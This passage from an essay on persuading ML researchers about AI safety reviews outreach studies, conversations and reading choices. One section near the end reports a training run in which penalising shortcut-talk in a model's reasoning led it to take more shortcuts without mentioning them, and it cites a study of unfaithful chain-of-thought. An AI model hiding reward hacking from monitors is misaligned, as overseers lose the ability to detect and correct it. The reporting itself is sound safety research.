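Experiments on the general public have been much bigger, and some separate content from style. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance and included a control group that saw no headlines. The other groups saw five news items about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed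 only in content.

The existential-risk headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing such catastrophes, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the evidence for an effect was weak after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Content can therefore change opinion by itself, but a study of 28 people would be unlikely to detect an effect as small as that of a few headlines.

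In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) edited the same articles about AI into two versions, one that described AI systems in human terms and one that avoided them. For 12 of 13 outcomes, the 718 readers' answers favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference. The result for the other outcome was inconclusive.

A separate group of 97 read a packet warning of catastrophe. Afterward they were less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to Carlsmith's talk. This part of the study had no control group, so some of the change may come from being asked the same questions again. Hou and colleagues suggest that substance may matter more than style. That remains a guess for ML researchers,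 because human-sounding language is only one feature of style and these researchers complained about others.

The subject can also make a message unpopular. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 paper, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. If researchers react similarly, part of Carlsmith's low score was due to the topic.

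Readers' prior familiarity with the arguments may matter as much as the text. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event where Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The average risk estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who knew only a little about the arguments beforehand, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten who called themselves experts on the arguments, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

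The audience had chosen to come, there was no control group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Ten experts are too few to establish a trend. But the pattern is a reason to record what researchers already know. If many of the pilot's participants had heard the arguments before, as one commenter thought, even an excellent reading might not have changed their views much.

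### A better test

A better test would give each researcher one randomly chosen reading, which would remove the effects of order. The organisers could commission technical and philosophical versions of the same material, with and without an explicit claim about human extinction, to separate style from content. They would need several texts of each kind, because a difference between one technical essay and one philosophical essay might come from other features of those two essays.

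They should also vary the author names shown to participants. A text with one famous and one unknown author can truthfully be shown with either name alone, or with neither, whereas inventing an author would deceive participants. A control group should read an equally long ML text unrelated to safety.

Participants would estimate the risk and say how much they agreed with specific claims, both before and after the reading. Whoever judges the written answers shouldn't know which text each participant read. The organisers could also record participants' actions, such as asking for more material or signing up for a course. About six months later, they could ask the two questions Gates asked the earlier interviewees: whether there had been a lasting effect on their beliefs, and whether they had done anything new in their work as a result.

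For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

n = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, about the gap between how much researchers liked the Steinhardt and Gates readings, requires about 175 people per group. For the two main comparisons, about 88 people in each of the four combinations of style and content would be enough, because everyone who reads a technical version counts towards the comparison of styles, whether or not that version mentions extinction. That makes roughly 350 people, plus 175 in the control group. Finding out whether technical writing helps more when a text mentions extinction would take about four times as many readers.

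Adjusting for people's earlier answers could roughly halve these numbers if those answers correlate with the later ones at 0.7. Without that adjustment, the test needs 525 people. At Field's response rate of 87 usable responses from 1,090 emails, that means about 6,600 invitations. This is a lot for a small outreach group but not for the wider field, since a 2023 survey cited by Kestin and Soares reached 2,778 AI researchers. If each of the 525 people read for half an hour, they would spend about 260 hours in total, compared with about 140 hours for the 28 people in the original survey.

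## Choosing readings and conversations for outreach to researchers

### What Gates and Burns recommend

Gates and Burns thought highly of the readings by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, but they advised people doing outreach to look for other kinds of material. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* they asked for more short technical primers on alignment, published papers to forward, and lists of problems that ML researchers can start on immediately.

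The ratings give some support to the call for primers but little evidence about papers or problem lists, because the eight readings included neither. Christiano's talk on research directions came closest to a problem list and ranked only sixth, but it maps the field for effective altruists and gives newcomers nothing to start on. Gates's interviews provide a better argument for problem lists, because researchers who might work on alignment often wanted a specific research question first. Some of those who weren't interested said they would need to see examples of the risks in existing systems. In *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub*, Gates asked which current papers a researcher from a given subfield should read before trying an alignment project.

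### Hobbhahn's conversations with academics

Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student in Tübingen, reached similar conclusions from between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with PhD students, which he describes in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022). The conversations ranged from short chats to invited talks, and some took place at a poster titled "AI safety introduction - questions welcome".

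Hobbhahn's main advice was to start with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see what goes on inside a neural network, rather than with existential risk or even alignment. People took him less seriously when the conversation opened with extinction. Early on, he tried to convince people to work on AI safety, but most conversations felt like failures because hardly anyone changes career after one chat. Conversations went better when he stopped doing that and explained why some people work on it, which also made him more willing to listen to criticism.

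He also recommended sending papers, even if only preprints, because PhD students and postdocs tended not to take blog posts seriously. A series of blog posts ranked first in the pilot, but Gates and Burns paid their participants to go through everything, whereas a researcher who gets an unsolicited link has to decide whether to open it. Researchers may be more likely to open a paper, even if they would enjoy a good blog post just as much.

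There is a bigger conflict over Cotra. Hobbhahn found that detailed arguments about how deep learning could go wrong, like those of Cotra and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, usually worked well. In the pilot, Cotra's essay came seventh of eight. Several differences could explain this:

- Hobbhahn was explaining the argument in person, and could skip whatever the listener already knew and answer objections as they came up. The pilot's participants had only the text, including its opening story about an eight-year-old who inherits a company.
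- Hobbhahn was judging the argument against opening with extinction, which went badly. The pilot compared the essay with seven other readings, several of them by well-known ML researchers.
- Participants in the pilot reached Cotra straight after Carlsmith's talk, the least popular of the eight.

Steinhardt's top-rated posts make nearly the same argument as Cotra's piece, so the argument itself probably wasn't the main problem with hers. Someone who likes Cotra's argument can reasonably use it in conversation with an ML researcher and send Steinhardt's posts as reading.

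### Gentle or direct

Hobbhahn's experience supports a gentle introduction, as do the pilot's written criticisms, in which participants disliked a focus on existential risk. Hobbhahn likened this kind of reaction to the scepticism he feels when people claim that nuclear power plants or fertiliser will end civilisation. Without a detailed mechanism, such a claim sounds like a bid for attention. A gentle start gives the speaker time to explain the mechanism. It also leaves a better impression on researchers who will never work on AI safety but who review its papers, teach its future students and help decide what gets funded.

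The case for being direct is that people may otherwise take up the wrong work. One commenter on the pilot worried that gentler pieces might persuade more researchers but lead them to topics that matter less for existential safety. Hobbhahn similarly found that many academics who wanted to contribute were more interested in describing their existing research as safety work than in changing it, and admitted to having done the same. Others thought AI safety meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. A reader of Hobbhahn's post replied that such misunderstandings will continue if people presenting AI safety avoid mentioning existential risk.

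Frankness also did less damage in the pilot than the written criticisms would suggest. Gates's talk was blunt about extinction and still did well.

It would be a mistake to treat this as a choice between mentioning extinction and leaving it out.

Existential risk came up in many of Hobbhahn's conversations, but only after about 30 minutes. Hobbhahn found it more persuasive to say that there are plausible arguments that AI could cause extinction and that experts are very uncertain than to say "We're all gonna die". The evidence is thin, but it favours starting with a technical problem and then stating the larger worry openly, explaining how the harm could happen and what the doubts are.

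### Honesty, and who might be wrong

In the comments on the pilot, Kaj Sotala and a commenter called devansh disagreed about whether the gentle approach is honest. Much depends on whether the sender goes on to discuss extinction. Every introduction leaves things out, and a speaker who starts with unreliable models and gets to extinction half an hour later hasn't deceived anyone. But it is deceptive to recruit a researcher while hoping they won't notice that extinction is the sender's main concern. A researcher who finds out later has good reason to distrust the next email.

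Hobbhahn's practice is somewhere in between. When a reader pointed out that his poster mentioned "catastrophic outcomes" from AI more powerful than humans, Hobbhahn replied that he was only advising against starting with existential risk. But he also wrote that he found it easier not to discuss the subject unless people asked, and a newcomer may not know to ask.

Another commenter objected to the whole exercise, arguing that studies like the pilot risk presuming that the arguments are correct and only the framing needs work. The commenter thought it would be more useful to find out why knowledgeable people disagree, and found it suspicious that EAs gave so little intellectual credit to AI researchers outside their movement.

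Gates replied that the interviews had covered researchers' reasons for disagreeing, and recommended the part of the talk that describes those reasons. Gates didn't find the disagreement suspicious, because EAs and AI researchers probably have different goals. Gates wrote that someone with a selfish worldview can rationally work on AI even if the risk is high.

The first half of this reply is stronger than the second. Gates had spent months collecting objections. But different goals can explain only why someone who accepts the risk carries on as before, not why many interviewees thought the arguments were wrong. A person doing outreach should be prepared to lose that argument sometimes, and asking for criticism along with each reading is an easy way to find the argument's weak points.

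### Reading compared with conversation

Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it caused them to take new actions in their work. Even if none of the other interviewees were affected, these are 43% and 12% of all 97.

These are good numbers for a single conversation, but the interviewees weren't asked which way their beliefs had moved, so someone who became more sceptical could truthfully answer yes. They were also answering their interviewer, and there was no comparison group. We also can't compare the 51% with the interest that Gates saw in survey participants, because the interviewees reported on themselves.

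One clear advantage of a conversation over a reading is that the person doing outreach can ask which claims a researcher finds hard to believe and follow up on those doubts. Thirty interviewees said at some point that AGI would never happen, and nine of them also estimated when it might.

Arkose, the nonprofit Gates founded, tried conversations on a larger scale, holding calls with 311 ML professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. The average call lasted 37 minutes, and 96% of the professionals had only one. Staff introduced existential and catastrophic risks, discussed research related to the person's field, and suggested jobs, funding or training. They could also introduce people to experts from a group of 41.

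Of the participants, 52% gave feedback immediately after the call, and 78% of those said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. If the call did not accelerate involvement for any of the others, the share falls to about 41% of all participants.

"Accelerated" usually meant something modest. In an earlier batch of 86 responses, Arkose found that 61.6% of people reported an acceleration of up to three months and 13.9% reported one of three to twelve months. Only three people (3.5%) reported a significant change of direction. The question also asked how much people expected the call to change their involvement, so the answers are partly predictions. Arkose sent another form six months later and said people had taken a variety of concrete steps, but it published few details for privacy reasons.

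The participants were also self-selected. Arkose emailed 200 to 500 ML professionals a week and 2.3% responded, so those who did were probably unusually curious. But according to Arkose's funding appeal, 46% of the people who came through these emails had no prior knowledge of AI safety, and another 25% had heard only vague arguments. The other participants came through sources like 80,000 Hours and tended to know more, so they may have already been entering the field.

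Arkose varied its pitch from person to person. It often stressed that AI safety is a serious field, with papers at top conferences and money for research, and it told professors about funding open to them. This fits Hobbhahn's observation that academics worry about being able to publish.

Calls are expensive compared with sending a link. Arkose asked for at least $200,000, on top of its remaining money, to continue for a year, and expected to hold 300 to 800 calls, or at least $250 to $670 per call. It didn't get the money and closed. Funders gave little or no feedback, but one of Arkose's guesses was that they feared poor outreach would put senior researchers off AI safety.

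### What has changed since 2022

The eight readings date from 2014 to 2022, and their examples are dated. Steinhardt and Bowman base their arguments on GPT-3, and a researcher reading them in late 2026 won't need examples from such an old model to be convinced that AI systems can surprise their designers.

Participants in the pilot wanted empirical evidence, and there is now much more of it. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers can read it to check for bad behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied to this written reasoning a penalty for taking shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives results from a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During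 training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less.

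This measured result resembles Steinhardt's thought experiment in a milder form. Training removed the visible sign of a behaviour without removing the behaviour. The result doesn't establish that the model had a long-term goal or was planning to deceive anyone, and a person who forwards it should say so.

For a researcher who would rather have a paper, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) reports a simple test. Models were asked whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of these contradictions reached 13% for one production model but was 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning. A researcher could start work on this problem immediately by repeating the test on current models.

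Researchers' opinions have also changed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. People can want a slowdown for many reasons, so this doesn't mean that half of them accept Carlsmith's argument.

Prominent researchers also discuss the worst outcomes more openly. Kestin and Soares point to the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In September 2026 Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's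 human extinction warning*. Being direct should be less risky than it was in 2022, now that people can quote figures whom ML researchers respect, although the ratings from the pilot can't confirm this.

### Matching a reading to a researcher

1. Ask what the researcher works on and what they have already heard about AI safety. There is evidence that prior knowledge varies widely, both from Gates's interviews and from Arkose's calls. That asking first improves the result is a judgement.
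2. Give a newcomer one short piece by an ML researcher for ML researchers, such as Steinhardt's posts. The pilot's ratings support this as a way to choose something they will like, but not as a way to change their mind. Adding a recent experiment to make up for the older examples is a judgement.
3. If the researcher knows the arguments and rejects them, find out which step they reject and send something about that step. Google's result suits someone who thinks monitoring will catch any problem. For someone who thinks advanced AI is far away, start with what current systems can do. Hobbhahn noticed that people who expected AI to transform the world soon took safety more seriously, but no experiment has tested this kind of matching.
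4. Offer a paper and a problem close to the researcher's own work. Hobbhahn suggested reward design to people in reinforcement learning, where models learn by trial and error, and interpretability, the study of networks' inner workings, to people who build neural networks. This step rests on his experience, Arkose's practice and what Gates's interviewees asked for.
5. Mention the risk of extinction before asking for any commitment, and explain how it might come about. This is a judgement about honesty more than effectiveness.
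6. Offer a conversation, invite criticism, and ask about six months later what the researcher has done differently. Gates's follow-up gives some evidence that a conversation can have lasting effects, but nobody has compared it directly with a reading.
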